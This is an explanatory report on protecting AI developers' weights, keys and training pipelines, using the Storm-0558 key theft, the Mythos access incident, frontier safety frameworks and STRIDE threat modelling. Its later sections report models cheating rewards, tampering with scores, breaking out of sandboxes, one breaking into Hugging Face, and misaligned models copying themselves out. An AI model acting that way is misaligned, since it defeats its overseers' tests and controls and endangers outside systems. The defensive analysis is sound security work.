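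A signing key authenticates data rather than decrypting it. When a user logs in to an email service, the login system issues a token, a small digital pass, and signs it with a private key. The email service checks the signature and lets the holder in. Anyone who has the private key can therefore make tokens for other users without knowing their passwords.

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft key to do this. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board, a panel of US officials and private-sector experts, reports that investigators link the group to the Chinese government. The board calls a cloud provider's signing keys the cryptographic equivalent of crown jewels.

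Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but it was still valid in May 2023. Microsoft had automated key rotation, the regular replacement of old keys with new ones, for its business accounts. It rotated keys for consumer accounts infrequently and by hand, then stopped in 2021 after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process. No automated system warned the responsible teams that active keys were getting old.

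The key should have worked only for consumer email. But at customers' request, Microsoft had listed its active consumer and business signing keys in one place, without adequately updating its token-checking software to tell the two kinds apart. As a result, Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organizations, accepted tokens signed with the consumer key. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the key and this flaw together gave the group access to essentially any Exchange Online account in the world. The key could also have opened other applications that trusted it, although Microsoft was confident from its logs that the group had used it only for email.

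The group got into mailboxes at 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. It used only a small part of the access the key gave it, probably because it chose its targets carefully to avoid detection. An organization that rated the key by the damage it caused would therefore rate it too low.

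The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. The department's security staff had written a custom alert for unusual mailbox access, using a log that was available only with a more expensive license. Few, if any, of the other victims had bought that license.

### What Microsoft could not establish

When the board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. It had investigated 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider and a quantum computer that could break the encryption. In September 2023, it said publicly that the key had probably leaked through a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved after a failure. Microsoft soon realized that it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key, but it did not correct the statement until March 12, 2024.

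Microsoft's leading hypothesis remained that operational errors had let the key leave the secure signing environment, and that the group then used an engineer's compromised account to find it in a debugging environment. The group had broken into Microsoft's corporate network in 2021 through the device of an engineer at a company Microsoft had acquired, but Microsoft has no direct evidence connecting that break-in to the key. If the hypothesis is right, the theft was a failure of the clean source principle, because a tier-zero key ended up in a less protected system. It is also unknown whether the group took other keys.

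The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable. This conclusion is sound even though nobody knows how the group stole the key, because retiring the key on time would have made it useless in 2023. The board also found that other cloud providers had controls that Microsoft lacked. That comparison is less independent, because the board relied on briefings from Amazon, Google and Oracle to describe their controls. In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, Joyce (2024), who was a member of the board, credited Microsoft with significant efforts to fix old systems and improve its basic security.

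### What the inventory should have recorded

A list that said only "consumer signing key, confidentiality high" would not have helped much. A more useful entry might have looked like this:

| Field | Entry for the 2016 key | Action it should prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | A named team | Answer alerts about the key |
| Planned retirement | March 2021 | Retire the key, or have a senior manager approve a delay |
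| Intended reach | Consumer accounts | Compare with the tested reach |
| Tested reach | Consumer and business email | Fix the flaw at once |
| Permitted locations | Secure signing environment only | Check anything that leaves it, including crash dumps |
| Withdrawal procedure | Steps for removing the key, and the services that would be affected | Rehearse before an emergency |
| Records | Every access to the key and every copy made | Investigate unexpected access |

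The tested reach matters most in this case. Someone filling in the entry from design documents would have wrongly written "consumer accounts". Microsoft could have found the flaw by signing a token with a consumer key and trying to open a test mailbox in a business account.

The board recommends keeping access records for as long as a key is active and for at least two years after it expires. For the 2016 key, that would have preserved about seven years of records by the time of the intrusion, and those records might have shown when the key left the signing environment.

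### The report of unauthorized access to Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic offered its Claude Mythos Preview model to a small number of organizations so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. It limited access because hackers could use the model to exploit such weaknesses. On April 21, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day Anthropic announced the limited release. Bloomberg relied on an anonymous source and documentation it had seen. The Next Web adds that the group provided screenshots and a live demonstration.

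Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group used this person's access. The group then used information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had obtained in the Mercor breach, to guess where to find the model. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that this information included the naming formats of earlier models. It also reports that the group asked Mythos only for simple things, such as websites, to avoid attention, and that the breach may have exposed other Anthropic models.

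Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access to its Mythos model through one of its vendors' environments. According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, the company had not detected a breach outside that environment or a compromise of its own systems. Anthropic does not appear to have published findings since, so it is unclear how many people used the model or when their access ended.

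The reports describe people using a running model, with no mention of anyone copying its weights. Anthropic's statement doesn't mention weights either, but it would be false if the systems that store them had been compromised. Someone who can only send requests depends on continued access to the service, and the company running it can record their requests, refuse some of them and close their accounts. These limits don't apply to anyone who has the weights and enough hardware to run them.

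Unauthorized use can still do serious harm. Someone might use the model to find a dangerous software weakness in an afternoon, and they would still know about it after the account was closed. They could also save the model's answers and train another model on them (distillation).

The exposed meta-asset in this case was the vendor's access. The model's location was not very sensitive, and being able to guess it should not have mattered. A service can check whether each account has permission to use each model, and a new model can start with no vendor accounts permitted. For every vendor account, the developer's inventory should list the person who uses it, the models it can access and its expiry date.

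### Protecting keys and credentials, and the costs

Keeping a key in specialized hardware makes it much harder to steal. A hardware security module, for instance, decrypts or signs data inside the device and does not release the key in readable form. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to protect weights in a similar way, by storing keys securely and decrypting data only inside the chip. They note that current commercial chips fall short, partly because their makers do not design them to resist physical attacks.

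A hardware security module does not prevent misuse by someone who has permission to use the key. If the only module holding a key fails, everything encrypted with that key becomes unreadable, so the developer needs at least one more module with the same key, equally protected and preferably at another site. Large services may also need more operations than the modules can handle. The Cyber Safety Review Board accepts that traditional modules may not be practical at some scales but still recommends storing keys in isolated systems.

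Short-lived credentials limit the damage after a theft. If a thief steals a 90-day credential at a random moment, it will work for another 45 days on average, compared with 30 minutes for a one-hour credential. However, every program has to keep renewing its credentials. If the login system fails for more than an hour, a training run that has lasted weeks might lose access to its storage. Renewing credentials halfway through their life would give staff at least 30 minutes to repair the system.

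Short token lifetimes do not help if the thief has the signing key, because the thief can make new tokens. A provider can catch forged tokens by recording every token it issues and rejecting any not in the record. Google told the board that it uses this method as much as possible. The method requires the record to be available whenever someone requests access, and it does not work for outside services that rely on the provider's logins.

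Rotation makes a stolen key expire even if nobody has noticed the theft. The board suggests replacing keys automatically, for example every month. To rotate a signing key safely, a company distributes the new key's public half to every service that checks signatures, starts signing with the new key, waits for old tokens to expire and then stops accepting the old key. If it distributes the new key too late, users can't log in. If it skips the last step, a thief can keep using the old key. Microsoft's outage shows that rotation can disrupt service, but automating and rehearsing it would have been a better response than stopping it.

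Encryption keys need a different procedure, because old data still depends on them. A developer can encrypt each checkpoint with a separate key and encrypt that key with a master key. To rotate the master key, it re-encrypts only the small checkpoint keys, not the 14 TB checkpoints. But if it destroys the old master key too soon, it may lose access to a backup whose key it forgot to re-encrypt. Rotation also doesn't help if a thief already has both a checkpoint and its key.

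Split control prevents one person from using the most powerful keys alone. A developer can divide a master key into five shares so that any three can rebuild it and any two reveal nothing about it. If each person holding a share is unreachable 10% of the time, independently of the others, the developer would be unable to rebuild the key about 0.9% of the time, compared with 41% if all five shares were required. Two-person approval applies the same idea to individual requests.

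Administrators also need separate machines for tier-zero work, with no email, web browsing or experimental software. That way, an intruder who compromises an administrator's everyday laptop can't capture the credentials for the key service. But an administrator who is away from the separate machine can't fix an urgent problem, so the developer needs spare machines and more people on call.

After a complete shutdown, the login system may need the key service to unlock its disks, while the key service needs the login system to identify its administrators, so neither can start. The usual solution is an emergency account that works without the normal login system, with its credentials locked in a safe. Staff should test the account regularly, and any use of it should trigger an alert because it can bypass many other protections.

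Finally, the developer needs an inventory of machine identities, the accounts and keys that programs use to authenticate to one another. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Automation is Key* uses the Microsoft case to argue that companies should manage these identities within their normal identity programs. In a training cluster, they might belong to the scheduler, the storage system, monitoring tools and thousands of temporary jobs. Each entry should list an owner, a purpose, an expiry date and everything the identity can access.

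Removing accounts from this list can cause outages, because an account that looks abandoned may belong to a backup program that runs only once every three months. Disabling such an account for more than three months before deleting it is safer, because staff can restore it quickly if something stops working.

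## How AI developers sort assets into protection tiers

An inventory lists a developer's assets, but not how strong an attacker each one should withstand. Large developers' public commitments specify this mainly for model weights. Most follow the if-then principle in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, under which a developer adds stricter safeguards, including some against theft of the weights, if a model reaches a certain capability.

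A developer has to test a model to find out what a thief could do with its weights, because nobody can tell from the file. The answer can change during training. This differs from government classification, where an official can usually rate a document by reading it.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic calls its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs). One part of ASL-3 limits harmful use of a model, and another protects the model's weights from theft. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company adopted the standard early, when its latest model didn't require ASL-3 but the company expected that upcoming models might. Anthropic first applied the standard to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

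In October 2024, Anthropic outlined controls for other assets as well as weights. It planned to classify its data, divide access by type of asset, and restrict who could see training techniques and hyperparameters (the settings that control training). It also planned to set up fake weights that would reveal an intruder who accessed them.

Under the 2025 versions of the policy, ASL-3 was meant to protect against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees and states that use broad, untargeted methods, but not states that single out the company. Until May 2025, the only insiders it explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic then extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. The standard kept its name, so readers need the list of attackers to know what "ASL-3" covers. The new exclusion is also hard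 to apply, because it isn't obvious whether someone like Linwei Ding, who used a notes application to get Google's files past its monitoring, counts as sophisticated.

### The policy now in force

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Three of its four capability thresholds bear directly on theft:

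| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons of these types | At least ASL-3, covering more kinds of use | Security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 |
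| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Research projects on extreme security, and AI analysis of logs from all critical development work | Roughly SL4, plus protection against insiders with the highest access, including the CEO |

The fourth threshold concerns AI systems that could sabotage the company from within.

Anthropic justifies the split by arguing that if one developer paused to build protections while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that SL4 became an industry recommendation and that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, although it did not lower any existing protection. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company promises to make a good argument for safety and then judges its own argument.

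The collective-action argument is weaker for security than for pausing. A developer that pauses may lose its lead, while strong security can help protect that lead by making the weights harder to steal. The argument still has some force because strong security slows research.

The threshold for AI research has become the most pressing. One way to meet it is for automation to double the rate of progress, which Anthropic defines as two years' normal progress in one. If a normal year brought a ninefold gain from more computing power and better algorithms, a year at the doubled rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic counts a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed.

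*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus on November 10, 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. The two statements are compatible. The forecast is the more useful trigger for security, because a developer can't build SL4 protections in the weeks between a test result and a release.

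Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for the industry but has not promised to meet SL4 itself. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated on October 19, Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 1, 2027. It hopes its current protections will stop most attackers who try to steal weights, but says it can't guarantee a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

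### What the other developers have promised

OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. Under the 2025 version of its framework, a model that reaches High needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. High capability in biology or chemistry also triggers security controls.

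Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework uses RAND's scale most directly. It recommends about SL2 for a model that gives serious help with cyberattacks or biological and similar weapons, SL3 for one that substantially accelerates AI development, and SL4 for one that can fully automate an AI research team. Meta's February 2025 framework restricts access to a high-risk model to a core research team and calls for stopping development of a critical-risk one. It requires security for a critical-risk model only as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. xAI's August 2025 framework sets a single standard of preventing a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical model information.

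| Developer | Assets named | What raises the protection | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Weights, training techniques and other valuable research | Help with weapons, or faster AI research | ASL-3 excludes sophisticated insiders and states that single out the company |
| Google DeepMind | Weights | Dangerous capabilities, each with its own level | Those that match the RAND level |
| OpenAI | Weights and research environments | High or Critical capability | The August 2026 announcements name no classes of human attacker, but treat the model itself as a threat |
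| Meta | Models under development | High or critical risk from cyberattacks or from chemical and biological weapons | Hackers and thieves, without classes |
| xAI | Critical model information | None stated for security | Motivated non-state actors |

These documents change quickly; Anthropic alone issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. The comparison covers only what developers promise, and they may protect their assets better or worse than they say.

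### The SL5 draft and California's SB 53

Thiergart and colleagues give a broader list of critical assets in their SL5 draft:

- covered models, which are frontier models that pass a capability threshold
- research and software that could help an adversary develop comparable capabilities
- inputs, which an attacker could use to poison a model or plant a backdoor
- outputs, which someone could use to distill or reverse engineer a model.

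Outputs are easy to overlook because a developer sends them to customers every day.

The draft lets each organization set the threshold for covered models, so two developers could follow it and protect very different models. It also treats a misaligned model that tries to copy itself outside the developer's systems or sabotage research as a kind of insider, although this version has no measures specifically for that threat.

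Requirements can differ by asset. The draft's building standards depend on whether the developer is defending only weights and keys or also guarding against sabotage and research theft. RAND's separate scales for weights and insights let developers make the same choice.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer secures unreleased model weights against unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law doesn't set a level of protection for the weights or require a similar description for research, training data or keys.

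*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) reports that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the framework's wording vague. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU's code, but it still bases its decisions on its older framework.

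### OpenAI's pause of work on Astra

A model can change tier before it is finished, as Astra did. In July 2026, another unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems. In response, OpenAI paused runs in its research clusters in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then checked each type of work before letting it resume.

OpenAI announced on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High.

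OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection and encryption for the weights. It also extended its monitoring requirements to cover all tool use by Astra, as well as reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

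By August 18, some Astra training and evaluation met the new standard, but OpenAI had yet to move many workloads to more secure environments. It moved safety and alignment work first. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the compute needed for the model use it covered. OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, a broader step than the restrictions on Astra.

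OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1, in *Path to Astra*. It had applied the stricter rules 25 days earlier because it couldn't rule that rating out.

Some of the delay was probably avoidable. A critic had pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the 2025 framework did not yet specify how to respond to Critical capabilities. In the weeks after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was still defining its stronger requirements for research. If it had written and tested those requirements sooner, it could have moved more of the work before Astra needed it.

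The new rules applied to activities as well as files. Astra's weights mainly need protection from theft while in storage, but they can attack other systems when running with tools. A model's tier therefore needs rules for where the model may run and what it may access. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described training frontier models with no live internet access.

### A tier table for a hypothetical developer

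A developer might adopt four tiers, each based on the attacker it should withstand. Tier A should withstand leading state-backed groups (roughly SL4), tier B insiders or crime syndicates (roughly SL3), and tier C a capable professional (roughly SL2). Tier D is for public material.

The developer puts an asset in tier A if it contains a capability above a danger threshold or gives access to another tier A asset. If changing an asset would be worse than reading it, the table lists a separate tier for changes.

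| Asset | Worst harm | Replaceable? | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a model above a danger threshold, released or not | A thief runs it without restrictions | No, because nobody can recall a stolen copy | A | Customers' access to the model doesn't give them the weights |
| Key service and login system | An intruder opens almost everything else | Keys are, once someone notices the theft | A | They take the tier of what they open |
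| Unpublished training trick | A rival gains months of progress | No, once the secret is out | B | Tier A rules would slow everyone who uses it |
| Full training codebase | An intruder alters a future model | The code is, but its secrecy isn't | B, A for changes | Many engineers need to read it, but few need to approve changes |
| Reinforcement-learning environments | An altered scoring program rewards harmful behavior | Only at high cost | B, A for changes | They shape the weights directly |
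| Filtered web data | Poisoned examples enter training | Yes, from the raw data | C, A for changes | Much of the text is already public |
| Stored outputs and customer conversations | Customers' secrets leak, or a rival trains on the answers | No | B | They combine private data with material for distillation |
| Asset registry and dependency maps | An intruder learns where to look | Partly, by moving assets | B | They shorten an attack but don't open anything |
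| Published weights | Users download a tampered version | Yes | D, B for changes | Secrecy no longer matters |

The training trick is the most debatable entry. If it would give a hostile state a large and lasting advantage, and only five people need it, tier A would make more sense because the stricter controls would disrupt little work. If other developers are likely to find it within weeks, even tier B may be excessive.

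### An old model's weights

Retiring a model doesn't make its weights less dangerous, even though a developer might want to move it to a lower tier because it no longer earns money and newer models are better. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 accordingly applied its security rule to stored models as well as deployed ones.

An old model can become more dangerous because a thief could fine-tune it with newer techniques or connect it to better tools than the developer had when testing it. Stelling and colleagues argue more broadly that developers may need to update safeguards even if the model stays the same.

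The strongest reason to lower an old model's tier is that anyone can already download an equally capable model. The comparison has to cover the ability that put the old model in tier A. For example, if a retired model is in tier A because it passed the threshold for biological weapons, a public model that beats it at coding and mathematics may still be worse at biology. The retired model therefore stays in tier A until someone tests both on biology.

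The old weights could also make a closely related newer model easier to steal, because a thief who has them would need to copy only the changes. A developer that doesn't need the old weights for research or legal records can avoid these problems by deleting them.

### A small model distilled from a secret one

Suppose the developer trains a 10-billion-parameter model on answers from its secret trillion-parameter model. The small model contains none of the large one's weights and scores lower on most tests. An analyst who judged it by size or average score would put it in tier C.

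That could be a serious mistake, because distillation can pass on one skill much better than the rest. If most of the training answers were about finding software flaws, the small model might be nearly as good as the large one at that task. The small model would also be far easier to steal. Compressed to 4 bits per parameter, it takes up 5 GB and can be copied in 40 seconds at 1 gigabit per second, while the large model would take 1.1 hours at the same compression.

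A small model distilled from a large one should start in the large model's tier and move down only after evaluators have tested it for dangerous capabilities. They should test it both as it is and after further fine-tuning, since a thief could fine-tune it to strengthen a weak skill or remove refusals. If it stays well below every danger threshold, tier B or C is reasonable even though the large model remains in tier A.

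The answers used for training need their own entry because someone who stole them could train a different small model, perhaps a better one. The developer also has to finish the tests before putting the small model on customers' phones, because it can't keep the weights secret after that.

### Vague commitments and undisclosed controls

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practice for each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies lost many of their points on measures that at least one competitor had already promised.

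Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how they would measure them, or phrases such as "as appropriate" for major decisions. A reader often couldn't predict what a company would do or check later whether it had done what it promised.

The scores measure whether a document contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company follows it. The scoring also involved judgment, the benchmark comes from industries with decades more experience, and the study predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. Even so, the criticism of vague wording is convincing for protection tiers, because staff can't apply a tier consistently if nobody has defined which assets belong in it.

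Developers have a reasonable case for withholding some details. Anthropic described its planned ASL-3 controls only in outline to avoid weakening them, and it redacts its roadmap to protect intellectual property and avoid informing attackers. Knowing which systems log access to weights and how quickly staff respond to alerts would help an intruder plan.

The case for secrecy is much weaker for the asset list, the trigger for each tier and the classes of attacker each tier is meant to stop. Anthropic disclosed that it excludes sophisticated insiders from the attackers it aims to stop, but a capable state would almost certainly have thought of recruiting one anyway. Outside reviewers could check the remaining details in private. Anthropic's policy provides for external review of its risk reports, and its August 2026 *Risk Report* includes a section on weight security.

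Redaction also protects less against the strongest attackers. Anthropic shares the full roadmap with all its full-time employees, so a state that recruits any one of them could probably read it.

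## A training pipeline drawn as a data-flow diagram

An asset should keep its protection tier wherever it goes, and most assets in a training pipeline move often. Unreleased weights may leave a well-guarded store for machines in another data center or for an outside company that tests them. A data-flow diagram lets an analyst trace each route and check the protection at every stop.

### The notation and STRIDE

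The diagram has five kinds of element. Shostack, in *Reinvigorate your Threat Modeling Process*, describes how to draw them, based on his work on Microsoft's secure development program:

- A circle is a process, meaning any code the team is responsible for.
- A drum, or a pair of parallel lines, is a data store.
- A box is an outside party, such as a person or another company's server.
- An arrow is a data flow.
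- A dotted line is a trust boundary.

The analyst then considers what could go wrong with each element. STRIDE is a checklist of six types of threat whose initials spell its name. Each type violates a different security property.

| Threat | Property violated | Meaning | Example in a training pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Impersonating someone or something | A machine poses as part of the training system and requests the weights |
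| Tampering | Integrity | Modifying data or code | An intruder alters a scoring program |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Denying an action | A vendor denies having sent a faulty file, and no record proves otherwise |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Exposing information to someone not authorized to see it | A program saves a checkpoint in a public folder |
| Denial of service | Availability | Cutting off or degrading a service | A flood of requests overwhelms the checkpoint store |
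| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | Gaining abilities without permission | A vendor's program takes over the machine it runs on |

Not every threat applies to every element of the diagram. An attacker can read, alter or cut off a data flow, for instance, but a flow has no permissions to expand. Shostack advises covering the whole diagram before going into depth, so that a team doesn't focus on attacks against one defense while a more basic one is missing.

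He also warns against treating an element of the diagram, such as a web server, as an asset. For him, digital assets are things an attacker wants to read, tamper with or deny others the use of. MITRE's definition is broader and includes servers. His warning is still useful here because checkpoints will leave the store that holds them, so the store and the checkpoints need separate entries.

### The pipeline

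In this example, a developer has a single pipeline from raw data to a released model. Websites and data vendors are outside parties. An ingestion process collects, screens and cleans what they supply, then writes it to the dataset store. The pretraining cluster reads from that store and saves its results in the checkpoint store.

A reinforcement-learning trainer loads a checkpoint and sends weights to rollout workers, the machines that generate answers. Evaluators test the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Researchers study it from their workstations, and a release process copies the approved version to the machines that serve customers.

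| From | To | What crosses | Trust boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites and vendors | Ingestion | Text, tasks and scoring programs | Outside world / developer |
| Ingestion | Dataset store | Files that passed screening | Quarantine / trusted data |
| Dataset store | Pretraining cluster | Training data | None |
| Pretraining cluster | Checkpoint store | Checkpoints | None |
| Checkpoint store | Reinforcement-learning trainer | Starting checkpoint | None |
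| Reinforcement-learning trainer | Rollout workers | New weights, again and again | Trainer / rollout machines |
| Rollout workers | Reinforcement-learning trainer | Answers and scores | Trainer / rollout machines |
| Research workstations | Pretraining cluster | Code and settings | Staff network / training systems |
| Checkpoint store | Research workstations | The model's answers, or weights for some experiments | Staff network / training systems |
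| Checkpoint store | Evaluation sandbox | The model, or access to it | Weight storage / evaluation |
| Evaluation sandbox | Internet | Nothing | Sandbox / internet |
| Checkpoint store | Release to serving | Approved weights | Training systems / public service |

The table contains seven trust boundaries. The three flows marked "none" run between systems that the developer trusts equally. If the developer moved the checkpoint store to a rented cloud service, two of those three flows would cross a new boundary.

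Most diagrams would omit the flow from the sandbox to the internet because nothing should cross there. Listing it gives someone a reason to check that the connection is closed.

### Vendor data into the dataset store

A vendor's delivery of a batch of reinforcement-learning environments involves two assets: the environments and the integrity of every model that will train on them.

| Threat | What could go wrong | Control |
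|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone uploads files with a stolen vendor password | Require the vendor's digital signature as well as a login |
| Tampering | Someone alters a scoring program after delivery | Check each file's hash again before training |
| Repudiation | The vendor denies having sent a faulty batch | Keep the signed original and a delivery log |
| Information disclosure | The vendor's account can open other vendors' files | Let the account add files but not read any |
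| Denial of service | One enormous upload fills the quarantine storage | Limit the size of each vendor's uploads |
| Elevation of privilege | The scoring program uses ingestion's permissions to change the dataset store | Run it on an isolated machine without credentials or network access |

A scoring program is code that the developer has to run, so it creates a risk of elevation of privilege. This risk is easy to overlook because the delivery looks like data. These controls do not replace screening for data poisoning.

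An environment can do harm without an attacker. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that by spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April, it froze changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks or scoring that a model could cheat. Each flagged environment had to be repaired and pass a new review before entering another training run.

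Anthropic then tested what such flaws can do by deliberately training a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the resulting model was willing to break out of its sandbox, attack other systems and tamper with its own reward. The model did not misbehave as much before this training. The test was extreme because all 80 environments were flawed, but it supports treating environment quality checks as a security control.

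Those checks can fail too. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use. A developer could require a second reviewer to approve each dismissal.

A developer also needs a way to undo damage that it notices late. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training after seeing signs of cheating, and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. A developer that deletes old checkpoints to reduce the risk of theft should keep enough of them to be able to roll back like this.

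### Checkpoints to reinforcement-learning workers

During pretraining, the working weights can stay in one cluster, and only checkpoints need to leave it. Reinforcement learning adds a repeated flow of weights, because the trainer has to send new ones to the rollout workers after every update.

A developer could avoid these transfers by training and generating on the same chips. *LlamaRL* (2025), which describes Meta's reinforcement-learning framework, explains why many use separate chips instead. Memory is the main limit on generating answers, and sharing chips leaves less of it. Separate machines can each be set up for their own task, and both can run at once. Meta's framework can update terabyte-scale models across thousands of chips in about two seconds, while an earlier framework took 111 seconds for a 70-billion-parameter model.

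The weights of the trillion-parameter model described earlier take up 2 TB. If the trainer sent a full copy to each of 20 rollout engines after each of 1,000 steps, 40,000 TB would cross the boundary. A stolen copy would add only 0.005% to that traffic, so an alarm based on volume would probably miss it, and the developer has to monitor where the weights go.

Weights are simplest to trace if they never leave the cluster. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026) describes training a model to operate a computer. The model practices on virtual desktops in a cloud service, but its weights stay in the cluster. Only instructions, screenshots and the model's responses travel between the cluster and the cloud service.

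Other designs send weights further. *ROSE* (2026) uses spare capacity on the machines that serve customers to generate training answers, so weights still in training cross into the serving cluster. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from the software company Cursor, describes uploading weight changes to shared cloud storage at every training step. Clusters in the US and Europe downloaded the changes and rebuilt the model, and an outside company, Fireworks AI, ran the inference.

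This arrangement has a security advantage because the rollout clusters don't need a direct connection to the training cluster, which an intruder could exploit. But anyone who has the starting version and can read the shared storage can rebuild the model. *NeMo-DCR* (2026), which compares ways of delivering updates, notes that with shared storage every rollout machine downloads each update separately. Each machine therefore needs permission to read the storage, and an intruder on any of them might be able to use that permission.

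Disclosure is the worst threat to this flow, and spoofing may be the easiest way to cause it. If a machine can pass itself off as a rollout worker, the trainer will routinely send it the weights. The trainer should send weights only to machines on an approved list, each with its own short-lived certificate. The developer should also log which machine received which version, so it can investigate a suspected leak.

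Tampering with a weight update could affect training as well as the workers, because altered weights produce bad answers that the trainer then learns from. In *AReaL-DTE* (2026), the receiving cluster checks that an update extends the version it already has, so it doesn't apply the update to the wrong version. The developer also needs a signature to confirm who created the update.

If someone blocks the updates, the run may stall or continue with answers from old weights. Tasks in which the model writes and runs code pose a more serious danger, because if that code runs on a rollout worker, a flaw in its isolation could expose the weights. It is safer to run the code on a separate machine that has no access to the weights.

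By August 2026, Anthropic had set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, required internal services to verify each other's identity, and reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that contain weights. The company has not published measurements of how much these changes reduced the risk of theft. A developer could also put the trainer and rollout workers in the same weight enclave, an isolated zone for the most sensitive weights.

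The asset list must also include copies of the weights in memory. *Laminar* (2025) keeps weights in the ordinary memory of rollout machines as well as in the memory of their chips. *TensorHub* (2026) tracks which workers hold each version of the weights and fetches it from them, without storing copies of its own. A developer could use such a tracker as a live inventory of the copies that a registry of storage devices would miss.

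### Models to the evaluation sandbox

For an evaluation, the developer can send the weights to the evaluator or keep them and provide access through an API. The API is safer for the weights, but its key becomes an asset because it may give access to an unreleased model without the usual safeguards.

Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection point METR had accidentally exposed. The stolen key gave access only to public models, and METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information.

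Anthropic now asks external evaluators to keep API keys out of the sandbox. A small program outside the sandbox can add the key to each request, so neither the model nor an intruder inside can read the key.

The sandbox also holds private test questions and a scoring program. If the model can read the expected answers or change its score, the result can't be trusted. The evaluator should therefore run the scoring program outside the sandbox and save a log there that the model can't edit.

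Anthropic warns that if a target is offline or a task is impossible, the model will often look for another way to finish, which may take it outside the limits of the test. The company asks evaluators to confirm beforehand that each task can be solved.

Elevation of privilege here means the model escapes the sandbox or gains access it was not supposed to have. The main control is to close every connection except the one to the model's API and verify this before each evaluation.

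### The evaluations that were not offline

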